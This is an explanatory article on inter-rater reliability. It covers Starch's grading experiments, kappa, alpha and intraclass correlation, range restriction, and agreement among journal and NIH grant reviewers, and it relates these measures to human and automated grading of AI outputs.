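# Inter-rater reliability of human graders, and what low agreement means for the human evaluation of AI outputs

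## Grading as a measurement

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which scores depend on what is being graded rather than on who grades it. It matters wherever decisions rest on trained judgement, such as when teachers mark essays, scientists review grant applications or doctors read scans. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, because developers ask people to judge the answers of AI systems, then use those judgements to compare and train the systems. An *item* is the thing being graded, such as an exam paper, a grant application or an AI answer, and a *grader* is any person who grades it.

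### The Starch and Elliott studies

In 1912 the psychologist Daniel Starch and a colleague, Elliott, published an experiment in which 142 English teachers, each at a different high school, marked the same two final examination papers. As Starch (1919), in *Educational Psychology*, later recounted, marks for the first paper ran from 64 to 98 out of 100, and marks for the second from 50 to 98. Many readers expected English to be a soft target. So the pair repeated the exercise with a geometry paper, which mathematics teachers marked anywhere from 28 to 92, and a history paper, which history teachers marked from 43 to 90. (Starch's text gives 118 geometry teachers and 70 history teachers; a modern review by Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues (2016), in *A Century of Grading Research*, lists 138 and 122.)

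Two extreme graders are enough to produce a wide range, so these figures overstate the typical disagreement. Half of the English teachers came within 4.0 points of the middle mark on the first paper and within 4.8 on the second. For geometry and history the distances were 7.8 and 7.1 points. Differences of that size can still move a pupil across a pass mark. In 2011 Hunter Brimi repeated the English study and got almost identical results, according to ASCD's *The Case Against Percentage Grades*. Brookhart and colleagues report that the 73 teachers in his study gave one essay marks that spanned 46 points and all five letter grades.

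Brookhart and colleagues found three early studies that defended teachers' marking. In one of them, Bolton had 22 sixth-grade teachers mark 24 arithmetic papers in 1927, found an average deviation of 5.1 points, and called the teachers consistent. Starch had found almost the same figure, 5.3 points, when ten English instructors at the University of Wisconsin marked ten freshman papers, but he took it as further proof of how badly teachers disagree. Whether five points is a large error depends on how much the papers differ, since it matters far more if they are all within six points of each other than if they are forty points apart. In 1928, Lauterbach's 57 teachers gave very different marks to the same paper but put the pupils in much the same order, which is what would happen if some teachers were simply harsher than others on every paper.

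### The score model

To sort out these possibilities one needs to split a score into parts. The economist and statistician Edgeworth was already doing so in 1888, when he separated chance from the severity of an examiner and from examiners' differences over particular questions. A compact modern version comes from Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who used it to adjust reviewers' scores at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference:

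*y = f + b + e*

Here *y* is the score that one grader gives one item, *f* is the item's quality as graders in general see it, *b* is the grader's leniency or severity, which is the same for every item, and *e* is that grader's particular reaction to that item.

Starch printed all hundred marks from his Wisconsin study. The table applies the model to the marks that three of his ten instructors gave to four of the ten papers. Each paper's *f* is its average mark from all ten instructors. Each instructor's *b* is that instructor's average over all ten papers minus the overall average of 78.7. The rest of each mark is *e*, shown in brackets.

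| Paper | Grader A (*b* = −13.2) | Grader B (*b* = 0.0) | Grader C (*b* = +6.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (*f* = 52.6) | 26 (−13.4) | 60 (+7.4) | 68 (+9.0) |
| Q (*f* = 79.1) | 64 (−1.9) | 88 (+8.9) | 86 (+0.5) |
| R (*f* = 80.0) | 72 (+5.2) | 83 (+3.0) | 91 (+4.6) |
| S (*f* = 87.5) | 83 (+8.7) | 77 (−10.5) | 88 (−5.9) |

Grader A's mark for paper S, for instance, is 87.5 − 13.2 + 8.7 = 83. Grader A is plainly severe, and an examinations office could correct for that by adding 13.2 points to every mark A gives. But this would not settle the disagreement over papers Q and S, since A puts S ahead by 19 points and B puts Q ahead by 11. Adding a constant to all of a grader's marks never changes how that grader ranks the papers, so this disagreement comes entirely from *e*.

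The third term, *e*, also includes everything the first two miss. A is far harsher on the weak paper P than A's general severity would predict, and comparatively generous to the strong paper S, which suggests that A uses more of the scale than the other graders do. A more elaborate model could account for how widely each grader spreads scores as well as how severe the grader is. In this model, differences in spread are part of *e*, along with differences of taste and carelessness.

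*f* also calls for some caution because it is a consensus among reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence call it objective quality, but they define it as the part of a score that all the reviewers share. The table estimates it from ten people who taught the same course in the same department.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Most researchers now use the names that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors gave these sources of disagreement. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be the same, such as two doctors' diagnoses of identical patients. Kahneman came to the subject through an insurance company, where he had underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but Kahneman told Frueh (2022) that the actual difference was closer to 50 percent.

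*Level noise* is variation in graders' general severity, the spread of *b*. *Pattern noise* is variation from each grader's own lasting reactions to particular items. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one grant reviewer who is always harder on quantitative proposals and another who is always harder on qualitative ones; the two may be equally severe on average. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might score the same item differently on another day. Kahneman told Greenberg (2021), in *Beyond cognitive biases*, about physicians who prescribe more antibiotics in the afternoon, when they are tired, than in the morning. He also said that pattern noise accounts for most of the noise between people.

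The squares of these amounts add together. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the book's formula as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern noise includes occasion noise. In Starch's ten-by-ten table, the standard deviation is about 5.2 points for *b* and about 6.5 for *e*, which combine to about 8.3. Severity therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the squared disagreement, and much of that comes from Grader A alone.

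The table does not show how much of *e* would recur if the graders marked the same papers again next week. Grader B marked paper S 10.5 points below the model's prediction. B may dislike that sort of essay and would give it 77 every time, or B may have read it last, late at night. Either could produce the same mark, and because B marked the paper only once, the two cannot be separated. A hundred more graders would not help, because each would also give one mark per paper, and that mark would combine both causes. Kahneman made the same point to Greenberg with marksmen. If each fires only once, the scatter on the target combines the differences between marksmen with the unsteadiness of each.

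The remedy is to have the same people grade the same items again without seeing their first marks. Starch did this, and the two sets of marks differed by an average variation of 2.2 points, or 1.75 after he allowed for teachers whose whole standard had drifted between sessions. He then split his total of 5.4 points by subtraction: 0.10 for differences between schools, 1.00 for severity, 1.75 for graders' failure to reproduce their own marks, and the remaining 2.55 for the different credit that teachers gave to the same merits and mistakes. This split is rough because average deviations do not add up in this way, which is why Starch's share for severity is so much lower than the one calculated from squares. His original 1913 paper had also put the last two components at 2.2 and 2.1. Regrading was still the right experiment, and others confirmed that occasion noise can change outcomes. Brookhart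 and colleagues describe a 1925 study in which Hulten had 30 English teachers mark five compositions twice, two months apart; on the second marking, a fifth of the compositions switched between pass and fail.

When no grader has graded the same item twice, researchers can sometimes estimate part of the pattern noise from features that items share. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, used experts' ratings of biomedical papers and tags such as "new finding" or "good for teaching" to estimate how much weight each expert gave to each kind of merit. If an expert favors new findings across dozens of papers, that preference is unlikely to be a passing mood. But if the tags don't explain an expert's reaction to a particular paper, that reaction could still be either stable or a passing mood.

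Language models now do much of the grading in AI research, and they can grade the same work differently on different occasions. Kahneman thought machines didn't have this problem. He told Frueh that an algorithm gives the same answer when it is given the same problem twice, which is true of a fixed formula. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) had the language model Opus grade identical slide presentations in two separate passes. Real differences between the presentations accounted for 0.77 of the variance in one round and 0.78 in the next, but these estimates are imprecise because there were only 34 pairs, and their intervals extend down to 0.31 and 0.44. The grades Opus gave within a session also seemed to rise or fall together, much as the grades of Starch's teachers did when their standards drifted.

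### Reliability and validity

Reliability concerns whether graders' scores reflect differences between the items. *Validity* concerns whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure, and scores can be reliable without being valid. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two conference committees that both pick papers by counting the references. The committees would make the same bad decisions. In the model, *b* and *e* would be close to zero, and *f* would be the length of the bibliography.

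The scores alone would not show whether the committees were biased. In the conversation with Greenberg, Kahneman compares this to looking at a shooting target from the back, where an observer can see how widely the shots scatter but not where the bullseye is. Noise is therefore much easier to measure than *bias*, the average error, even though the two count equally in the standard formula for overall error, which is bias squared plus noise squared. This is one reason so much research reports agreement and so little reports accuracy. It can also make consistency look like a safer goal than it is. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, because if they all made the same errors, a certain type of paper would be rejected every time.

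Disagreement can also have good causes. Suppose a statistician and a clinician review an application for a drug trial. The statistician marks it down because the sample is too small to detect the effect, and the clinician marks it up because patients badly need the treatment. Both are right about the part they understand, and replacing one with a copy of the other would improve agreement but make the review worse. Hesselberg and colleagues accept this argument up to a point, since very high agreement may mean that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. But the funder still has to reach a decision, and the researchers compare the situation to taking a temperature twice. A thermometer can be trusted if its readings differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason.

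How to treat *e* depends on what kind of question the graders are answering. Sibony stressed to McKinsey Quarterly that variability is noise only when it is unwanted. Two different diagnoses of one patient cannot both be correct, but two people can like different poems without either being mistaken. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) makes this distinction formally. Under its objective model, labels are noisy measurements of a hidden value. Under its subjective model, each label is a valid judgement from a population whose members really differ. The same scores can fit either model. Averaging them is the obvious choice under the objective model, but under the subjective model it may produce an opinion that nobody holds.

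### Human judgement in AI work

AI developers rely on human graders for three jobs, and the measurement model applies to each. The most visible is ranking. Evaluators show a person two answers to the same request, usually from different AI models, and ask which is better. This choice is called a *preference judgement*, and evaluators tally many of them to rank the models. A harsh grader is harsh on both answers, so general severity largely cancels out of the comparison, but *e* remains.

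People also supply the standard for *automated graders*, language models that judge AI outputs or other work in place of a person. Developers test an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with a person's, treating the person's verdict as the correct answer, or *gold label*. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes methods that use a single human rating per item for this purpose, so one person's severity and mood affect what counts as correct. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) argues that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned standard, now that models match or exceed human reliability on some measures of text quality.

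The third job is training. Developers collect preference judgements in bulk and use them to train a *reward model*, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of output people chose. They then train another AI model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model gives each output a single score, even if the people who made the choices had different tastes.

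## How agreement is calculated

Suppose a developer asks two people to judge whether each of 100 AI answers is acceptable. This invented table counts their verdicts.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Grader A rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest summary is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. If graders A and B both accept the same 40 of 100 answers and both reject the same 30, their agreement rate is 70%.

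They would have agreed on many of these answers without reading any of them. A accepts 60% of the answers and B accepts 50%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the answers and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which makes 50% agreement by chance. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, *kappa*, that corrects for this:

*κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)*

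Here *p* is the agreement rate and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. For the table, κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, so A and B got 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means the graders agreed less often than expected by chance.

Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example of why the correction matters. Observers A and B each say "yes" to 20 of 100 cases, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Observer C says "no" to every case and also agrees with A on 80. Kappa is 0.37 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

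Kappa is also an estimate, and it is imprecise when there are few items. Bland gives the standard error of kappa as √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *c*)²)), where *n* is the number of items. For the 100 items in the table above, the standard error is 0.09 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58, which is too wide to tell mediocre agreement from fairly good agreement.

Kappa's weak point is how it defines chance agreement. McHugh (2012) points out in *Interrater reliability* that *c* is the agreement two people would reach if they guessed independently on every item, giving each verdict as often as they actually did. Trained graders don't guess on every item. They may guess on a few hard ones and know the answer to the rest, in which case kappa subtracts too much for chance.

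### When nearly all items get the same verdict

Suppose the developer improves the model, and the same two people judge 100 new answers. Both accept 88, both reject 2, and each rejects five that the other accepts. Their agreement rate has risen to 90%, but each now accepts 93% of the answers, so chance alone would produce 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% agreement. Kappa has therefore fallen from 0.40 to 0.23. This fall in kappa despite higher agreement is called the *prevalence effect*. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing it in 1990.

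*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested whether six language models could give Persian equivalents of English idioms. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as an expression that does not exist in Persian. They agreed on 90.2% of GPT-4.1's outputs, with a kappa of 0.80. They agreed on more of Qwen3-235B's outputs, 95.9%, but kappa was only 0.58. This is because Qwen had made up 94% of its idioms, so two people who assigned labels at random in Qwen's proportions would agree on about 89% of outputs. For GPT-4.1, whose labels were more evenly distributed, chance agreement would be about 50%.

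Hosseini and colleagues think that Qwen's outputs were easier to judge, since a native speaker quickly recognises an invented idiom, while GPT-4.1 produced more borderline cases. They report a similar contrast for a second task, in which the models had to find an idiom for a given meaning. Agreement was 94% and kappa 0.58 for Qwen, against 91.5% and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. The 0.58 is probably a mistake, because only about 69% of Qwen's outputs in this task were invented, and with labels that varied this much, 94% agreement implies a kappa of about 0.87.

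The prevalence effect would appear even if graders' skill never changed. Bland works out kappa for two graders who each reach the correct verdict with probability *q*, whatever that verdict is, and who err independently:

*κ = s(1 − s) / [ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + s(1 − s) ]*

Two graders who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, regardless of the share of items for which "yes" is correct. Their kappa is 0.81 if "yes" is correct for half the items, 0.45 if it is correct for one in twenty, and 0.14 if it is correct for one in a hundred.

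How much a low kappa of this kind matters depends on how the verdicts will be used. In the second invented example, both graders accepted 93% of the answers, so a developer who only wants to know what share is acceptable gets the same figure from each. But the two graders rejected 12 answers between them and agreed on only two of those. If the developer wants to find and fix the bad answers, the graders' lists will be very different, which the 90% agreement rate doesn't show.

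*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where kappa showed a real difference between pairs of automated graders that their agreement rates did not. Small language models judged whether answers to medical questions suggested lab tests or a specialist. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of answers, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly every verdict was "no" and they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.2% of answers, but their kappa was 0.375.

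Statisticians have proposed other corrections for chance, and James describes several. Bennett's S assumes that all verdicts are equally likely. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that stays low when the verdicts are lopsided. For the second invented example, S is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, while kappa is 0.23. Because the coefficients can differ this much, no single one is much use to a reader who cannot see how often the graders gave each verdict.

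McHugh recommends that researchers calculate both the agreement rate and kappa. She discusses a laboratory study in which people and a machine looked for abnormalities in biological samples and agreed on 94.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.555. She says a laboratory director could not tell from these numbers whether the staff needed more training. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters tried out a hospital checklist, and one item had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. On five other items, every rater always gave the same answer, so chance agreement was also 100% and kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

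### More graders and finer scales

Cohen's kappa works for two graders who have judged the same items. *Fleiss' kappa*, from 1971, works for more than two. Each item's score is the share of all possible pairs of graders that agree. If four out of five people accept an answer, six of the ten pairs agree, and the item scores 0.6. The average score over all items replaces *p*, and *c* is calculated from how often the whole group used each verdict. The graders can be different people for each item, but every item needs the same number of them. Bland applies Fleiss' kappa to ten analysts who watched recordings of family discussions and classified 40 statements as made in the role of an adult, a parent or a child; kappa was 0.43.

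Large AI labelling projects often break that rule, because workers come and go and some items end up with more labels than others. *Krippendorff's alpha* copes with such gaps. It starts from disagreement:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

Alpha also works with any kind of scale, provided the researcher defines the distance between two verdicts. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference.

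Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when two graders have labelled everything, although James says they are equal in that case. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each grader's verdicts separately, whereas alpha pools them. Suppose A accepts 80 answers out of 100 and B accepts only 40, all of them among A's 80. They agree on 60 answers. Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17, because alpha penalises the whole difference in severity between the graders. When both graders are about equally severe, the two coefficients are nearly equal.

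With ordered categories, calling a patient's health "good" instead of "excellent" is a smaller disagreement than calling it "poor". *Weighted kappa* accounts for this by giving partial credit for near misses. *Cohen's Kappa*, a University of York teaching handout, compares a general practitioner's and a health visitor's ratings of 366 patients on a four-point scale from poor to excellent. Unweighted kappa was 0.13, and merging the four categories into two raised it to 0.31. With all four categories, weighted kappa was 0.23 when penalties were proportional to the number of steps between the ratings, and 0.35 when they were proportional to its square. Because the choice of weights affects the result, researchers should choose them before seeing the data and report which ones they used. The handout suggests that most people probably accept their software's default.

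### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items:

*ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)*

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Two choices account for most of the differences in their results. The first is whether a grader's general severity counts as error. The ICC measures *absolute agreement* if it does and *consistency* if it doesn't. The second is whether the ICC describes one grader's score or the mean of several graders' scores.

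Starch's Wisconsin marks show how much this matters. For the three instructors and four papers in the table of the previous section, the consistency ICC of a single grader is 0.68 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.50. For the mean of all three graders the values are 0.86 and 0.75. All four numbers come from the same twelve marks, and an article could report any of them as "the ICC". (Four papers are far too few for a serious estimate. Koo and Li advise at least 30 varied items and three graders.)

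Consistency is enough when the same people grade every item and only the ranking matters, because a harsh grader is then harsh on everyone. Absolute agreement is the right choice when there is a fixed pass mark, or when different people grade different items and the outcome depends partly on who gets a lenient grader. In peer review, each paper or application usually has its own set of reviewers. For such cases, Koo and Li recommend a *one-way* model, which puts differences in severity and all other disagreement into a single error term. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating the different forms side by side where the data allow it. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some graders are systematically harsher than others. In the Wisconsin example, the gap between 0.68 and 0.50 is mostly due to Grader A.

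### Range restriction

Three of those four papers were of similar quality, and the fourth, paper P, was much worse. Removing P lowers the consistency ICC from 0.68 to below zero, even though the other marks stay the same. This happens because all three instructors agreed that P was the weakest paper but agreed on little else.

The more alike the items are, the lower the reliability coefficient, even if graders disagree as much as before. This effect is called *range restriction*. Suppose graders' errors have a standard deviation of 8 points (a variance of 64) and the quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 16 points (a variance of 256). The ICC is 256 / (256 + 64) = 0.80. If an examiner removes the weakest and best essays, leaving a group whose quality has a standard deviation of 4, the ICC falls to 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.20, although two graders would still typically differ by the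 same number of points on any given essay.

The Norwegian grant reviews that Hesselberg and colleagues analysed contain a similar pattern. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, a review differed from the average for its application by only 0.54 points, the least of the four funders, and yet Dam had the lowest single-reviewer ICC, 0.18. At the Kavli Trust the average difference was 1.00 points and the ICC was 0.26. Dam's scores were bunched together, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against 1.64 at Kavli. (Kavli used only twelve reviewers, so its figures may reflect those individuals.)

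The prevalence effect is the same phenomenon for yes-or-no ratings. Fleiss showed that kappa is a kind of intraclass correlation, and when nearly all the answers deserve a "yes", there is very little variation between items.

A low ICC among similar items does not by itself show that the graders are careless or unskilled, since they might do very well on a more varied set. Researchers have argued about whether a low ICC of this kind is just a statistical artefact in the case of grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. But a funder still has to choose among similar applications, and Hesselberg and colleagues point out that if other reviewers would probably have reversed a decision, the process is unreliable whatever the cause.

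### Verbal labels

Many articles describe their coefficients in words, most often using the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977. Bland prints this scale next to Altman's version. McHugh proposed a stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out in full.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | slight | poor | none |
| 0.35 | fair | fair | minimal |
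| 0.50 | moderate | moderate | weak |
| 0.70 | substantial | good | moderate |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | very good | strong |

None of these boundaries is based on an experiment or theorem. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* reports that Landis and Koch described theirs as completely arbitrary in their article. Bland prefers Altman's wording partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. McHugh set stricter boundaries because doctors may change how they treat patients based on a study whose data collectors barely agreed.

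The labels also don't adjust for how many items deserve a "yes". On Landis and Koch's scale, the two graders who are each right 95% of the time would have "almost perfect" agreement when half the items deserve a "yes", "moderate" agreement when one in twenty does, and "slight" agreement when one in a hundred does. For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent, though they also state that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability.

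### Averaging several graders

One way to make scores more reliable is to average them. If graders' errors are independent, the mean of *k* scores has the same item variance as a single score but only 1/*k* of the error variance. Putting this into the definition of the ICC gives the *Spearman-Brown formula*:

*R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

Here *r* is the reliability of one grader's score and *R* is the reliability of the mean of *k* graders' scores. To find how many graders a target requires, one solves for *k*:

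*k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))*

With a target of 0.75, this simplifies to *k* = 3(1 − *r*)/*r*. The table uses three single-reviewer values that Hesselberg and colleagues cite from research on grant review. The lowest and highest come from an early study of the US National Science Foundation, and the middle one from a Norwegian funder.

| One grader | Mean of 2 | Mean of 4 | Exact *k* for 0.75 | Graders needed |
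|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 14.6 | 15 |
| 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 7.3 | 8 |
| 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 6 |

Each extra grader raises reliability by less than the one before. With one grader, reliability is 0.29. Adding three graders raises it by 0.33, and adding four more raises it by only another 0.15.

The formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. If they share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and the formula counts the bias as part of the items' quality.

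### From correlation to agreement on pairs

A correlation of 0.34 is hard for most people to interpret. A more natural measure is how often two graders would put a random pair of items in the same order, which also suits AI evaluators because they often work with pairs of answers.

For each grader, take the difference between the scores of the two items. If the graders' scores have a correlation of *r*, so do these differences, and the graders order the pair alike whenever both differences have the same sign. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, this happens with probability

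*P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

with the angle in radians. For *r* = 0.34, arcsin(*r*) is 0.347, and *P* is 0.50 + 0.11 = 61%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.75 gives 77%, so even two graders at the bottom of Koo and Li's "good" range would order almost a quarter of pairs differently. The relevant coefficient is the consistency form of the ICC, since severity cancels out of a comparison.

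These percentages are so low partly because both graders make errors. A single grader agrees more often with the consensus of a very large number of graders. The correlation between one grader's scores and that consensus is √*r*. When *r* is 0.34, this correlation is 0.58, and the formula gives 70% agreement.

Ties are the most common problem with this conversion. Graders using a seven-point scale often give two items the same score, and the agreement rate then depends on whether the researcher drops those pairs, counts them as half an agreement or forces a choice. The conversion also requires random pairs. When Starch's three instructors graded four papers, they all agreed on every pair that included the weak paper P, but on the remaining pairs any two instructors agreed only a third of the time. An evaluator who compares two models of nearly equal quality is selecting closely matched pairs,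 and should expect less agreement than the formula predicts.

### From agreement to accuracy

Sometimes each item has a right answer, as when graders check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each grader is right with probability *q*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

*p = q² + (1 − q)²*

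and therefore *q* = (1 + √(2*p* − 1))/2. If two graders agree on 71% of items, √0.42 is 0.65 and *q* is about 0.82. The equation has a second solution, 0.18, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree with each other. Only outside knowledge can rule it out.

Under the assumptions above, 80% agreement between two graders corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, so 11% of verdicts are wrong. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so 20% disagreement produces wrong verdicts equal to 10% of the total. The remaining errors are on items that both graders get wrong, which count as agreement. People sometimes mistake the agreement rate for accuracy, as McHugh does when she says that 80% agreement means 20% of the data are wrong.

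The York handout derives the same equation and calls it "a very strong assumption" that accuracy is unrelated to the correct verdict. Graders may be much better at recognising good answers than at catching bad ones. Graders may also differ in skill. If one is right 95% of the time, 71% agreement implies that the other is right only 73% of the time.

Shared errors distort estimates of accuracy from agreement the most. Suppose that a fifth of the items are confidently written but false, and that both graders accept all of them as true. To reach 71% agreement overall, the graders need to agree on only 64% of the remaining items, which corresponds to 76% accuracy on those items. Their accuracy over all the items is then 61%, whereas the simple formula gives 82%.

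A milder version of this happens whenever some items are harder than others. In the example with a correlation of 0.34, two graders put 61% of pairs in the same order. By the accuracy formula, each would match the consensus 73% of the time. The true figure is 70%, because both graders tend to go wrong on the same close pairs and so their errors aren't independent.

If there is no right answer, *q* does not measure accuracy, but the same formula still gives the rate of agreement. Suppose readers are choosing between pairs of poems, and 82% of them prefer the same poem in every pair. Two readers picked at random will agree about 70% of the time, as often as two graders who are each right 82% of the time.

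## How far expert reviewers agree, and where their disagreement comes from

### Journal manuscripts

Journal editors usually send a manuscript to two or more scientists in the same field, so their files hold decades of paired judgements. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. At an ICC of 0.34, two reviewers would put 61% of random pairs of manuscripts in the same order. If reviewers recommended acceptance half the time, at a kappa of 0.17 they would agree on just under 59% of manuscripts, compared with 50% by chance.

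The mean ICC of 0.34 depends on how the studies are averaged. They ranged from 28 manuscripts to 1,983, and the larger ones tended to report lower agreement, so a method that gives them more weight produces a mean of 0.23. Publication bias is one possible reason for the pattern, since small studies may be more likely to be published if they find high agreement. Bornmann and colleagues consider studies that report high agreement less credible.

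One step in the calculation lowers the average, however. Nine of the 44 coefficients behind the 0.34 were ordinary correlations between two reviewers' scores, and the method squares these to get reliabilities. But if the two reviewers are equally severe, the correlation between their scores is already the reliability of a single reviewer, so a study that found 0.30 counted as 0.09.

Discipline, decade and double-blind review (in which reviewers do not know who wrote the manuscript) did not help to explain why some studies found more agreement than others. The causes of disagreement are hard to identify from journal records because many reviewers see only one manuscript from a given journal, so a low score could reflect a harsh reviewer or a weak paper. Grant reviewers usually score several applications each, which makes it easier to work out why they disagree.

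### Twenty-five NIH applications

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), about three scientists score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and a panel then discusses the more promising ones and gives final scores. Outside researchers cannot see the records of real reviews, so a team based at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (Pier, 2018) recreated the process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt and the other nine only after the applicants revised and resubmitted them.

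The reviewers produced 83 scores, about two each, and the estimated ICC was zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. They agreed no better in their written critiques, as measured by counting the strengths and weaknesses each reviewer listed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports Pier's finding that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. For example, one might list four weaknesses and give a 2, while another might list four and give a 5. A conversion table for each reviewer could in principle correct for that, but the reviewers had also found different strengths and weaknesses, which a table would not fix.

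The reviewers also met in four simulated panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for individual scores before the meetings, 0.67 for final scores within a panel, and −0.05 for final scores between panels. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but different panels that discussed the same application agreed no more than chance would predict.

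Pier (2017) looked for an explanation in what panel members said to each other. Members spent about half an hour in total, across all four meetings, on what the team calls score calibration talk, in which one member comments on whether a score fits the scale or the criticisms. Panels that did more of this converged more (a correlation of 0.94), but four panels are too few for this to prove much. If each panel works out for itself what deserves a 2, its members will agree with each other but still differ from other panels. Hesselberg and colleagues warn in their Norwegian study that members may also converge because they defer to a senior colleague or anchor on the first score they hear, in which case their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

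### The range restriction reply

In 2021 a group of statisticians argued that an ICC near zero should be expected for these 25 applications, because the selection was narrow: all of them were good enough to win funding in the end. They were replying to writers who had cited the result as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. The statisticians had the scores of 2,076 NIH applications, a random sample that included rejected ones. Over this full range, the ICC was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the mean of three. In a smaller biomedical programme with 72 applications, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When the statisticians kept only the best-scoring NIH applications, the ICC estimate fell to exactly zero once less than 69% of the sample remained.

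The full-range figures refute the claim that NIH review is arbitrary. The analysis of the best 69% is less convincing, because the statisticians ranked the applications by the same scores they then used to measure agreement. Suppose scores are normally distributed, each application has three reviewers, and the ICC of one reviewer is 0.34. If we keep only the half with the best average scores, those averages lie close together, but the three scores behind each average are as far apart as before. The averages then vary less than reviewer disagreement alone should make them vary, so the formula gives an ICC of zero. Yet the applications in this half still differ in quality, and if new reviewers scored them, the ICC would be about 0.24.

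Pier's reviewers were new in this sense, since NIH panels had already picked the applications. Such applications come from roughly the top 18%. Under the same assumptions, if the panels' scores were as reliable as the mean of three reviewers' scores, range restriction would lower the ICC for new reviewers from 0.34 to 0.21. If the panels had ranked every application perfectly, the ICC would fall to 0.10. For the expected ICC to fall below 0.14, the top of Pier's interval, the panels' ranking would need a reliability of about 0.87 or more. Range restriction therefore explains a good part of the fall, but it explains all of it only if NIH panels are much better than three reviewers at picking the best applications.

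This is a rough model, and real scores bunch near the top of the scale. The statisticians' second point is harder to answer. With two or three reviewers per application, the usual estimation method often returns exactly zero when the true ICC is small but positive. An experiment with 83 scores cannot distinguish an ICC of 0.05 from 0.

A wider set of applications makes a better test of agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 proposals for the R01, NIH's main research grant. NIH had funded half of these proposals on first submission and rejected the other half, which it later funded in revised form. The real panels had given the funded half an average score of 1.9 and the rejected half 3.9, and had thought four of the rejected ones too weak to discuss. Each proposal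 received about 26 reviews, so the estimates are far more precise than Pier's.

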